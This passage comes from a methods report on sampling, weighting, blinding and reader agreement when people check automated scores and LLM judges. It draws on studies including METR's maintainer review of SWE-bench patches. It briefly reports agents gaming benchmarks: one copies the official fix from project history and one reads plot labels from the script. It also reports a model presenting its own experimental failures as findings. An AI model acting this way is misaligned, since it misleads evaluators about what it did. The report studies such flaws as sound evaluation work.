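| Access to the answer | 1,081 | 333 | 62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ambiguous answer format | 895 | 163 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | 895 | 167 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The F1 scores and the precision figure already allow for the extra flagged transcripts in the sample. They are imprecise because so few flaws were confirmed. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.59 to 0.86 for the highest figure and from 0 to 0.33 for the lowest. The ranking of the flaws is still plausible, because commands often fail in agents' transcripts and only someone who knows how a benchmark should work can tell which failures are faults. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, software packages are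 missing intentionally because installing them is part of the task.

Some flaws were obvious once a person read the transcript, though the benchmark's pass-or-fail result would not have revealed them. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot, but the agent read the labels from the plotting script. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, one agent found the official repair in the project's history and copied it, including its comments. CORE-Bench also failed agents that called a line "light blue" when the expected answer was "blue".

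Other cases stayed ambiguous after reading. In the security benchmark CVE-Bench, an agent broke into an application with a secret key that it seemed to remember from its training data. The key was public, so using it could count as either a leak or fair background knowledge, and the reader and both scanners gave the case a 1, meaning "potential". In KernelBench, one instruction called for only the final code and another for code that compiles and works, and readers again chose a 1. Mohl and colleagues report that readers usually gave doubtful cases a 1, while scanners often scored them higher. Some of the measured false alarms may therefore be cases that were doubtful to both readers and scanners but received scores on opposite sides of the cut-off.

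The people who graded the test set could see the scanners' output, which may have pulled their grades toward it and made the scanners look better. Mohl and colleagues also warn that readers probably missed some flaws in long transcripts full of code.

Readers graded 298 transcripts in the development set for one flaw, access to the answer, without seeing the scanners' output. Their grades can be used to check how many flaws a reviewer would find by reading only the transcripts on which the two scanners disagreed. The scanners disagreed on 32 transcripts, and 8 of these (25 percent) had the flaw. They agreed on the other 266, of which 24 (9 percent) had the flaw, and both scanners missed 12 of those 24. The flaw was more common among the disagreements, but a reviewer who read only those would have found a quarter of the flawed transcripts.

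### How many cases to read

Suppose a reader goes through randomly drawn transcripts and finds no flaw. How many must the reader get through before concluding that fewer than 5 percent are flawed? Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80 percent of the flaws in what they read. If 5 percent of transcripts were flawed, the chance of finding a flaw in any one of them would be 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of finding nothing would be 0.96. For n transcripts, the chance of finding nothing at all is 0.96 multiplied by itself n times. The reader wants this to be 5 percent or less:

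0.96ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 74, which Mohl and colleagues round to about 75. Dividing 3 by the product of the two rates gives a quick approximation, here 3 / 0.04 = 75. Readers who never missed a flaw would need 59 transcripts, and a scanner that caught only half would need 119. For these two cases, the formula gives 119 and 239 when the limit is 2.5 percent. Mohl and colleagues give 99 and 199, which fit a limit of 3 percent.

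The calculation assumes that the transcripts are drawn at random from the group in question and are independent of one another, and that someone confirms every suspected flaw. It also shows that finding no flaws in a small sample proves little. If readers find none in 25 unflagged cases, they can rule out only a rate above about 14 percent, so a group of 900 unflagged cases could still contain more than 120 missed flaws.

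Estimating a rate takes more reading than ruling one out. According to Mohl and colleagues, about 200 transcripts give an estimate within five percentage points when the true rate is below 10 percent. Estimating a scanner's sensitivity takes even more reading, because only flawed transcripts provide information about it. An estimate within ten points requires about 100 flawed transcripts, which means reading about 1,000 chosen at random if one in ten is flawed. Even with extra flagged transcripts in the sample, the study had fewer than 100 confirmed examples of each of the four transcript flaws it examined.

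### Weighting the cases

Reading as many flagged as unflagged cases distorts any figure that combines the two groups. Weighting each case by the number of cases it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number read from that group, corrects this. The method is called inverse-probability weighting because the weight is one divided by the chance that the reviewer would pick the case.

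Suppose a score flags 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer draws 25 flagged and 25 unflagged cases at random and finds flaws in 15 of the flagged cases and one of the unflagged cases.

| Group | Cases | Read | Flaws found | Weight of each case | Estimated flaws in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 25 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 25 | 1 | 36 | 36 |

The reviewer found 16 flaws, of which the score had flagged 15. Each of those 15 stands for four flagged cases, and the one missed flaw stands for 36 unflagged cases, so the weighted sensitivity is 60 / (60 + 36), or 62.5 percent. Without weights, it would be 94 percent. Weighting also lowers the overall rate of flaws, from 16 in 50 (32 percent) to 96 in 1,000 (9.6 percent). Precision is 60 percent with or without weights, since it involves only the flagged group. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*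 (2026), which checked a judge with a fixed quota of cases per group, reports precision instead of accuracy for this reason.

The same thing happens with real data. Mohl and colleagues had readers grade transcripts for ambiguous answer formats. The GPT-5.4 scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts they found flawed, or 70 percent, but its sensitivity after weighting was 25 percent.

Weights remove the distortion but do not make a small sample precise. In the example, the weighted result depends heavily on a single missed flaw. If the reviewer had found no missed flaws, the estimated sensitivity would be 100 percent, and if the reviewer had found two, it would be 45 percent. A 95 percent interval for one flaw in 25 cases runs from about 0.1 to 20 percent, so the score could have missed anywhere from one flaw to about 180. Even if the flagged group contained exactly 60 flaws, the sensitivity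 could be anywhere between about 25 and 98 percent. Reading 200 unflagged cases and finding eight flaws would narrow that range to roughly 46 to 79 percent.

The best split depends on the purpose. To estimate an overall rate, Liu and colleagues recommend dividing the cases into groups by score and reading from each group in proportion to its size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this by estimating a model's accuracy on exam questions. They grouped the model's answers by its stated confidence and checked 200 of them. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from every group, and 2.46 when the numbers were proportional to group size. In the example, though, proportional reading would mean five flagged cases and 45 unflagged ones, and five are too few to find out why the score produces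 false alarms.

Weights work only for cases that the reviewer drew at random within a group. A case picked because it looked interesting doesn't represent its group, so the reviewer should leave it out of the estimate. It also helps to record each case's group and the group's size before reading begins, because the reviewer can't work out the weights later from the selected cases alone.

### Two audits that mix targeted and other cases

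In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on tasks in English, Spanish and Chinese. A model might receive instructions in Spanish about an English text and have to answer in Chinese. Automated scoring labeled each answer on whether its meaning was correct, whether it was in the correct language and whether it followed the format rules. An answer succeeded only if it passed all three.

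People then audited two sets of answers. They overrode at least one label in 186 (18.2 percent) of the 1,022 borderline cases that the researchers had marked while developing and validating the scoring, and in 22 (7.3 percent) of a sample of 300 unmarked routine answers. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the scoring handles most routine cases consistently.

That is true of individual answers, but there were far more routine answers than marked ones. Each model gave 2,430 answers, for a total of 48,600. If the 1,022 were all the marked cases and the 300 represent the rest, about 3,500 routine answers have a scoring error, compared with 186 marked ones. Even at the low end of the sampling error, around 5 percent, the routine total would be more than 2,300. Pooling the two sets would give an override rate of 15.7 percent, which describes neither set. Weighting each set's rate by its group's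 share of all answers gives about 7.6 percent.

In the routine set, the rate at which auditors changed the final success label was also 7.3 percent. That is much larger than the 0.2-percentage-point gap between the second- and third-ranked models, whose success rates were 82.2 and 82.0 percent. Errors that affected every model equally might not change the ranking, but the audit was not designed to test that, and Zhan and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

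Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, audited translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Three models translated 15,493 passages each, and Metzger, who is trained in Pali, read 500 of the 46,479 translations. The selection used nearly every kind of case:

- 150 to which a panel of strong LLM judges had given poor quality scores
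- 100 with better scores in which the same models, this time with an existing English translation to compare, had found an error
- 80 on which a strong and a weaker panel of judges disagreed
- 70 that looked good on every measure
- 50 with good scores although the Pali was unusual
- 50 random controls

The selection was meant to test the judges where they were most likely to fail. Metzger found errors in 190 of the 500 cases, or 38 percent, and states that this is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole collection.

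Another sample of 3,000 translations was used to estimate error rates for the whole collection. It contained the 500 riskiest translations in a preliminary ranking, plus 500 drawn at random from each of five lower bands. LLM judges labelled these translations with the help of the existing English version, and found errors in 18.1 percent of the sample and major errors in 6.9 percent. To estimate the rates for the collection, each of the 500 riskiest translations was counted once, because all of them were in the sample, and each of the others was counted as about 18 translations. This weighting gave estimates of 12.2 percent for all errors and 2.9 percent for major errors.

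The ranking worked, since 28 percent of the riskiest 500 had a major error and no other band exceeded 5 percent. But by the weighted estimates, about 90 percent of all major errors were outside those 500. In both audits, the suspicious group had a higher error rate, but most of the errors were in the ordinary group because it was much larger.

Metzger's 500 readings also show how selecting cases can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The LLM judges found 97.4 percent of the translations that Metzger considered wrong, missing only five. But they passed just 213 of the 500 translations, whereas by the weighted estimate they would pass about 88 percent of the whole collection. If five in 213 of all the translations they would pass were also wrong, they would miss nearly 1,000 errors, and their sensitivity would be about 79 percent. This calculation is rough because the 213 were not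 a random sample of passed translations, but it suggests that 97.4 percent is too high for the whole collection.

### When reviewers read only flagged cases

Reading only the cases a score flags gives a good estimate of precision, because each reading either confirms a flaw or exposes a false alarm, but it gives no information about sensitivity. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read all 100 flagged cases might confirm 60 flaws. Anywhere from none to all of the other 900 cases could also be flawed, so the total could be anything from 60 to 960. Choi and colleagues derive limits of this kind for any partly read collection. A useful estimate within those limits requires reading a sample of the unread cases.

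Reading only flagged cases also pushes later revisions toward flagging fewer cases. Every error the reviewer sees is a false alarm, so the natural fix is a stricter rubric or a higher threshold. Precision then improves with each round, but the score may also miss more and more cases it should have flagged, which the reviewer never sees.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this if readers check only what at least one judge selected. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares several ways for people and language models to pick relevant records for a research review. The researchers could confirm a record as relevant only if at least one of four workflows had passed it on for checking. They confirmed 316, but the study cannot show how many relevant records all four workflows rejected. Of the confirmed records, 175 appeared in at least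 eight of the nine sets of selections. Seven appeared in only one set, and people had selected all seven. Without the human workflows, the count would have left out those seven, and the models would have seemed to miss fewer relevant records than they did.

The opposite mistake is to stop at the random sample of unflagged cases. If a reader finds a missed fault in that sample, the reviewer can search the remaining unflagged cases for similar faults, perhaps by looking for the same phrase or kind of prompt. These extra cases help explain why the score missed the fault, but they should be left out of the weighted estimate because the reviewer chose them for resembling a known miss.

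## Reading the cases and recording the judgments

People have to read the chosen cases in a way that somebody else can check. The reviewer arranges most of this before the reading starts, by deciding who reads, what the readers can see, and what they must write down before discussing the cases.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this kind on computer code, titled *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to software, and merging it means accepting it. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in which agents repair real software, scores each repair by running tests on it. METR asked whether the people in charge of the software would accept the repairs that pass.

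### Who reads, and with what context

In general, the readers should be people whose judgment the score stands in for. Experts and crowd workers can reach different verdicts on the same text, so the choice of readers affects the result. METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. A good programmer from outside scikit-learn could have said whether a patch works, but not whether it follows the project's conventions.

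The person who picked the cases should not be the only reader, because they know what the review might find. In a small review they often have to read anyway, so an independent second reader is more important.

Readers need enough context to judge the text as its real audience would. METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood when the problem arose, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, where they normally work. Someone who saw only the changed lines could not have told whether they broke other parts of the project. For a pair of chatbot answers, readers need both prompts in full, since an answer that seems to blame an employee may be using evidence from the prompt. Readers also need the written statement of what the score should and should not measure.

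When part of the normal context is unavailable, every reader should get the same instruction about it. METR could not keep the projects' automatic checks running on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them not to object to missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

### What to hide

Readers should record a verdict before they see the score. Someone who knows that two answers both got a 5 starts by assuming they are equal and needs a reason to change their mind. Seeing an LLM judge's written explanation is worse, because it also includes an argument for the score. Readers also should not know why a case was chosen, whether it came from the flagged group, which model wrote the text, or what another reader thought.

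METR hid the source of each patch from the maintainers, but they were told about the tests and so knew the score. They were told the same thing about every patch, so this is unlikely to have made them favour one model over another. It may have made them check less carefully whether a patch worked, in which case they would have accepted too many patches.

A coordinator can give each case a neutral number, shuffle the order and keep the scores in a separate file. Group labels are harder to hide because they are often part of the text. In Han's surface pairs, where the prompts differ only in a label such as Black or White, the coordinator could replace the label with "Person A" in both prompts and both answers. A reader could then say which answer assigns more blame without knowing the person's group. This would fail for an answer that mentions stereotypes about emotional women, because the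 reader could still infer the group.

Hiding the source can also fail without the coordinator noticing. Maintainers may recognise a human patch that their project merged years ago, as METR warns, or spot a model's habits of style. After the last case, the coordinator can ask readers to guess where each text came from. If they guess much better than chance, the source was not really hidden from them.

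Showing readers the score after they record a verdict is useful, as long as they enter any revised verdict in a new field and leave the first one unchanged. Some readers will find that they overlooked a sentence. Others will stand by their verdict, and those cases are the most informative about the score.

### What each reader writes down

The record should let a stranger find the words behind a verdict. A form for the opening example, with its two answers about interruptions, could look like this:

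| Field | What the reader enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the property is present, and how strongly | Unequal blame, 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 |
| Confidence | How sure the reader is, from 1 to 10 | 8 |
| Passage | The exact words that support the verdict | "try making your points shorter" |
| Reason | One sentence linking the passage to the verdict | Only the second answer asks the employee to change |
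| Doubt | Missing context that could change the verdict | Did this employee mention speaking at length? |
| Version and position | The version of the definition, and the place in the reading order | Version 1, case 7 of 40 |

The strength of a difference and the reader's confidence in it need separate fields because a reader can be certain that a difference is slight. Recording the passage each reader relied on matters when two readers give the same verdict. If one relied on the advice and the other on the opening sympathy, they have read the texts differently, but an agreement coefficient would count them as a match.

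METR's maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason for any rejection. They rated their confidence and how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100 percent. They also noted how long the review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves, and added written comments. Some rejections still ended up in a category for undocumented failures, so the record doesn't show what was wrong with those patches.

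A one-sentence reason also helps the reader stay consistent. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) judged eight entries in an AI safety competition and wrote a sentence for each score on what had earned it and what had kept it from being higher. When a later entry seemed to deserve the same score, Schipper compared it with that sentence instead of relying on memory. Schipper also let each question on the list affect only one score, so that a good layout did not raise the score for method. This is one judge's account of a single weekend's entries, but writing down the reason takes almost no effort.

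### The second reader and the control cases

A second reader should start with a blank copy of the form the first reader used, and both should submit their records before they discuss the cases. In a review of 20 to 50 cases, the second reader can usually read everything. In a larger review, it makes sense to give the second reader every case the first reader found doubtful, plus a random sample of the rest.

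Readers will usually agree less on the doubtful cases, so each set of cases needs its own agreement figure. An overall figure needs to be weighted, like any other estimate that combines groups sampled at different rates.

Discussion can then correct simple mistakes, such as overlooking the word "not". Because it is meant to settle differences, it also pushes agreement towards 100 percent, so any agreement coefficient should be calculated from the verdicts readers gave before the discussion.

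Two readers can differ because the text is ambiguous or because one of them is inconsistent. Having a reader judge some cases twice helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a reader sees 15 cases twice, a week apart, and changes a yes-or-no verdict on three of them. If both readings are equally noisy, each departs from the reader's usual verdict about 11 percent of the time. A score that always matched the usual verdict would therefore seem wrong on about one case in nine when checked against a single reading.

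The coordinator also mixes in unmarked cases with a known answer, to test whether readers recognise what they should. METR, for example, mixed the AI patches with 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had previously merged. It divided the scikit-learn patches at random between that project's two maintainers, so each patch had only one reader and METR could not measure how often two maintainers agree on the same patch.

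### What the maintainers accepted

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human patches, but on average they rated the patches 90 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of the patches got a rating of 80 or more, so most of the rejected ones must have been close to mergeable. A form with only "accept" and "reject" would not have shown this.

METR therefore took 68 percent as the highest acceptance rate that any source of patches could expect from these maintainers, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34 percent of the problems, the model's adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50 percent. The test score needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

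The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected and did not send most of them to a maintainer. On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their adjusted rates, which are the raw rates divided by 0.68. These gaps are consistent with the models passing the tests on about 58 percent of the problems and satisfying the maintainers on about 23 percent, or 34 percent after the adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge even after the adjustment, although these averages put the share nearer 40 percent.

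Dividing by 0.68 is a special case of the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend. It assumes that maintainers accept 68 percent of acceptable patches (a sensitivity of 0.68) and no unacceptable ones (a specificity of 1). If they accepted 10 percent of unacceptable patches, the corrected rate for the model at 34 percent would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41 percent instead of 50.

The 68 percent baseline is also imprecise. It comes from only 47 control patches, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent, and the same model's adjusted score could be from 43 to 63 percent. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. The baseline may also reflect changes in a project's standards in the years after a merge, as well as inconsistency. Reporting both the raw and the adjusted gap, as METR does, is best. Both are large compared with their standard errors of 2.2 and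 2.7 points.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches explain the gap. Some patches did not solve the problem, had bugs, or broke other code, which are faults the tests were meant to catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style, which the tests do not measure. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work. With Claude 4 Opus, many of the former test failures became patches whose only fault was code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models in this respect.

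METR also checked for the opposite error, in which the tests fail a good patch. The maintainers read 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found a wrongly failed patch for only one problem, or 3.7 percent. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 19 percent, so the check rules out a very high rate but not a moderate one. The result also gives some support to the division by 68 percent, because the maintainers seldom accepted code that the tests had found broken. They could still have been lenient towards code that works but is badly written.

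METR does not present the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally answer the reviewer's comments and try again, and better prompting might remove many of the faults. The maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 problems, and all the patches came from one agent set-up. It is also not clear that the gap is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

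### Grading newer models by hand

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, has since graded much stronger models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt without human help.

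*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used a rubric of the items on which Epoch would evaluate an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on average. The paper still counts such a result as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much is left to do, since the models may have met the easier items.

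One fault they describe would be easy to miss unless a reader followed the work from beginning to end. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only whether the report stated a clear finding could have given it credit.

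The second round, in November 2026, covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a top score did not mean that a model could do this work as well as Epoch requires.

METR's control patches are a reason for caution about the 100 percent mark, however. Reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. Epoch's employees might also miss some items on their rubric if graders didn't know whose work it was. Grading some finished staff work the same way, unlabelled, would show how far a competent person falls short of 100 percent.

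### When readers can see the verdict

In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians review a language model's diagnoses in maternal and child health. An automatic evaluator had already compared each diagnosis with a reference answer. Both clinicians read the same 35 cases, which the researchers had selected to include many failures. The evaluator had marked 10 of the diagnoses correct and 25 incorrect, and the clinicians could see its verdicts in the workbook where they entered their ratings.

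Readers who can see the automated verdict may look for reasons to confirm it, or accept it when a case is borderline. Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing, because a reader who objects has to be ready to explain why. Two readers who both lean towards the verdict will also agree more with each other, so their agreement doesn't show that they judged independently.

One clinician accepted 26 of the 35 automatic verdicts and the other accepted 33. They disputed only verdicts of "incorrect", and the first clinician also disputed both of the verdicts that the second did. The automatic evaluator may well have been stricter than the clinicians, for instance about missing details in a diagnosis. But the clinicians may have looked less closely at diagnoses already marked correct, and without blinded readings nobody can tell the two explanations apart.

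Their agreement with each other was low on most questions:

| Question | First clinician said yes | Second clinician said yes | Same answer, of 35 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the automatic verdict right? | 26 | 33 | 28 | 0.30 |
| Did the model overthink? | 15 | 12 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Did it underthink? | 13 | 3 | 21 | −0.02 |
| Did it invent a finding? | 2 | 0 | 33 | 0.00 |
| Did its answer match its reasoning? | 26 | 34 | 25 | −0.05 |

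On a five-point scale of clinical acceptability, they gave the same rating in 15 cases and were within one point of each other in 29. The weighted kappa, which counts bigger differences more heavily, was 0.20.

Kappa was highest for the question about the visible verdict, which may be because the verdict influenced the clinicians or because the question was clearer than the others. The low kappas for the rare faults are not very informative, as with any label that readers rarely use. The kappa for overthinking is more informative because both clinicians used that label often. The instructions defined overthinking as at least three repeated passes through the possible diagnoses without new information, and the clinicians were asked for a supporting quotation. They still disagreed on 13 cases, so asking for a quotation does not by itself make readers agree, but it does let a reviewer see where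 their judgments differed.

The wording of the first question also lowered its kappa. If a clinician who disputed an "incorrect" verdict thought the diagnosis was correct, then the first clinician accepted 19 diagnoses and the second accepted 12. They still agree on 28 cases, but kappa for these implied verdicts is about 0.61, twice the figure in the table. Asking "Is the diagnosis correct?" would have recorded the clinicians' own verdicts directly, without their needing to see the evaluator's.

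Adewuyi and colleagues left the benchmark's scores unchanged, but they list the visible verdicts and the low agreement among their limitations and propose a blinded review as a next step. A reviewer can measure how strongly seeing the score influences readers by showing each reader the score on a random half of the cases. If readers side with the score on 90 percent of the cases where they see it and 75 percent where they don't, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. With 35 cases, this estimate would be very rough. The readers of Mohl and colleagues' benchmark transcripts could also see the automatic output on the test set, but they graded several hundred transcripts, which would have been enough for a useful comparison.

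### Standards that change during the reading

Readers can start out blind and independent and still judge the fortieth case differently from the first. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after a study in which nine practitioners graded language-model outputs. Although people need criteria to grade, they work out what those criteria are as they go. Some of the criteria also depended on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

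Drift can change what a reader looks for or how much of it the reader requires. In a review of blame, one reader may notice at case 15 that an answer can blame a person by giving that person tasks, and start counting advice as evidence. Another may keep the same definition but grow more lenient after a run of bad answers. Either way, the early and late verdicts are no longer comparable. If the reader judged all of one model's answers before another's, the drift would look like a difference between the models, so the answers should be shuffled. METR sent out its patches in waves that each contained several models' work. No problem appeared twice in a wave, which also kept the maintainers from comparing two solutions side by side.

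Schipper checked for drift with a short script that compared the average scores for the first four entries with those for the last four. The score for presentation had risen from 2.50 to 3.25 on a five-point scale. Schipper took this as proof of a falling standard, but the numbers alone are weak evidence. The eight scores were one 1, one 2, four 3s and two 4s, and of the 70 ways to split them into two halves, 36 give a gap at least that large in either direction. Schipper got better evidence by rereading the four early entries, and decided that two of the judgments held and two had been too harsh.

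Even this reread could have been biased, because Schipper already suspected that the early scores were too low. A safer method is to reread some early and some late cases in mixed order, with the first verdicts hidden. If a reader changes four of ten early verdicts and one of ten late ones, the reader's standard has probably shifted. If the reader changes three of ten in each group, ordinary inconsistency is more likely.

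It is harder to tell whether a changed standard is better, because the change will feel like progress to the reader either way. The reader may have noticed part of the property that the first definition left out, such as blame conveyed through advice, or may have fitted the definition to the sample. For example, if three lopsided answers happen to contain the word "overreact" and the reader adds that word to the list of evidence, the new rule will describe those three cases perfectly but may be useless for the next hundred.

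Cases that nobody has read yet can help show whether a revised definition is an improvement or only describes the cases that prompted it. The reviewer freezes the new definition and gives it, with a batch of unread cases, to a second reader who has not seen the original ones. If the two readers agree more than they did under the old wording, and cite similar passages, the change probably does more than describe the old sample. A rule fitted to a few odd cases will often fail this test, but passing it does not prove that the definition is valid, since both readers may share an assumption.

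If the reviewer revises the definition partway through, the early cases need to be reread under the new one. Otherwise the result mixes verdicts made under two definitions. The record should keep the old verdicts next to the new ones, each labeled with the version of the definition used. The review should say if its conclusion holds only under the revised definition, especially if the reviewer wrote the revision after seeing which cases the score got wrong.

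## Sorting the cases into anchors, boundary disagreements and mismatches

Once two people have recorded their verdicts separately, the reviewer can sort the cases by how the verdicts compare. Han published a record of this for 20 cases, in which the second reader judged each case without seeing the first reader's verdict. In most entries, the reader answered yes or no to whether two answers differ in stance and rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. For a few cases, the readers wrote a description instead, such as "shared withdrawal".

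Han counts eight anchor cases with broad support, six hard or boundary disagreements, and six score-object mismatches, where the main pattern lies across several answers or does not match what the score measures. The table lists Han's case numbers by class and by view. In the surface view, prompts differ only in a group label. Structural prompts describe roles without labels, and conditional prompts add evidence.

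| View | Anchor cases | Boundary disagreements | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1, 4, 7, 11, 13, 18 | 8, 10, 16 | none |
| Structural | 5 | 2, 17, 19 | none |
| Conditional | 6 | none | 3, 9, 12, 14, 15, 20 |

Han selected the cases, so the counts do not measure how common each class is. The 20 cases also come from only ten prompt families, three of which supplied three cases each, so they are less varied than 20 cases from 20 different families would be.

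### Anchor cases

A case is an anchor if the second reader independently reaches the same verdict as the first, even with less confidence. Both readers found a difference in six of the eight anchors, and neither found one in the other two.

Case 1 is the pair about why people might judge a woman, or a man, to lack emotional control in a workplace conflict. The model attributed the judgment of the woman to stereotypes and the judgment of the man to his behaviour, such as anger and a raised voice. The prompt mentioned neither, so the model added behaviour that makes the judgment look deserved. Both answers describe the judgment as other people's, but only the answer about the woman presents it as a mistake. Both readers were highly confident that the answers differed.

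This case can support the claim that the two answers differ in stance and that people can see the difference without being told what to look for. A stance score of zero for this pair would need an explanation. The case can't show that the difference is unjustified, since women may face this stereotype more often. It also can't show that the model would explain the two situations differently a second time, because it includes only one answer to each prompt.

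An anchor can also reflect a difference that came from the prompts. In case 5, one structural prompt describes a role in which other people readily see assertiveness as threatening and a mistaken judgment can do lasting damage to a reputation. The other prompt describes a role with less of both problems. The model's answers repeat these conditions fairly closely. Both readers found a difference between the answers, with medium confidence. The pair is a reasonable test of whether a score can detect a difference, but poor evidence that the model introduced this one. In case 4, which covers the same conflict with the labels Black and White, neither reader found a difference.

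Case 18 is a low-difference control about how competent a Chinese or an American job candidate seems. Both readers found no difference and were highly confident, so a score showing a large gap here would probably be wrong. But the control covers only the surface prompts. In case 19, the structural version of the same family, the first reader found a difference and the second did not. Both readers said no only on cases 4 and 18, so the record also provides little evidence about how often either reader reports a difference that isn't there.

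Case 7 is a weaker anchor than the others. Both readers found a difference between two answers about diversity hiring, but the first was highly confident and the second was not, because the prompts were lopsided. Han counts the case as broadly supported. A rule that required both readers to see a difference of similar size might exclude it, but we can't tell from the record, which includes the readers' confidence but not the size of the difference they saw. Cases 1, 6, 13 and 18 are safer for a claim that depends on a single example, because both readers were highly confident about them.

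### Boundary disagreements

A case belongs in this group if the second reader did not find the same pattern at the same strength as the first. In all six cases, one reader gave a clear yes and the other a clear no. Han's rule is that a study's main claims should not depend on such cases.

In case 10, on a women-only safety or support space, the first reader found a rich justification on one side and recorded a difference, while the second reader recorded no difference. Both were highly confident, so asking them to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

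Careful readers could reasonably disagree about case 13, a similar pair. One prompt asks why people might defend a scholarship for Black students, and the other asks why excluded White students might call it unfair discrimination. The first answer supports the scholarship with facts, citing existing inequalities and a history of exclusion that it is meant to counteract, while the second reports what the students "interpret" and "feel". But the second prompt asked how the students might describe their exclusion, so an answer about their perceptions follows naturally. Both readers still found a difference, with high confidence.

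Case 17 is about language support and comes from the structural prompts. The first reader thought, with medium confidence, that one answer treated a person's language as a lasting shortcoming. The second was highly confident that the answers did not differ, because both explained the situation in structural terms. These observations are compatible, because an answer can attribute a situation to a person's circumstances and still describe that person as lacking something.

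Other disagreements are only about strength. In case 8, the first reader saw a justification based on redress and the second saw a weak remaining difference. In case 16, the second reader saw a mild shift that the first considered too weak or ambiguous to count. On a scale from 0 to 3, the readers might have been one point apart in each case. A finer scale would do little to resolve the disagreement in case 17, which is about what the difference would consist of.

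In *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree*, Zhang (2026) tested one likely cause of disagreements like case 17. Suppose a tweet accepts climate change but attacks a carbon tax. Two people can both understand the tweet and still disagree about whether it is for or against the statement that climate change is a real concern, because one gives more weight to the science and the other to the policy. Zhang had three graduate students label 300 texts on five topics, first with one overall stance and then separately on three aspects of each topic. Zhang measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance but is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided categories.

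Agreement, measured by AC1, was higher on every aspect of every topic than on the overall label. For texts about school closures, AC1 was 0.21 for the overall label and averaged 0.71 for the separate aspects. For texts about Joe Biden, the figures were 0.87 and 0.95. The difference may be smaller than it looks because the aspect figures leave out any annotation that marked the aspect as not addressed, so disagreements between students about whether a text mentioned an aspect would not have lowered them.

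Han already looks for stance in four places: causes, responsibility, the benefit of the doubt, and how reasonable a complaint seems. A reader could give a separate verdict on each. If the readers of case 17 then differed only on responsibility, the reviewer would know which part of the definition to work on. If they agreed on all four, their overall disagreement would be about how to combine the four verdicts.

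Another approach is to settle such cases by rule, as Zhan and colleagues did with a written policy for edge cases in their multilingual tasks. Most of the labels that people overturned involved a few recurring problems, such as whether a paraphrase had the right meaning or whether an answer broke an instruction to output nothing else. A rule works well for an output format, since any clear convention will do. A rule for stance would also make readers agree, but only by deciding the point they dispute.

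A boundary case can't count for or against a score until somebody resolves the disagreement. For case 10, a judge's score of either 0 or 2 would match one reader's score but not the other's.

### How well the two readers agreed

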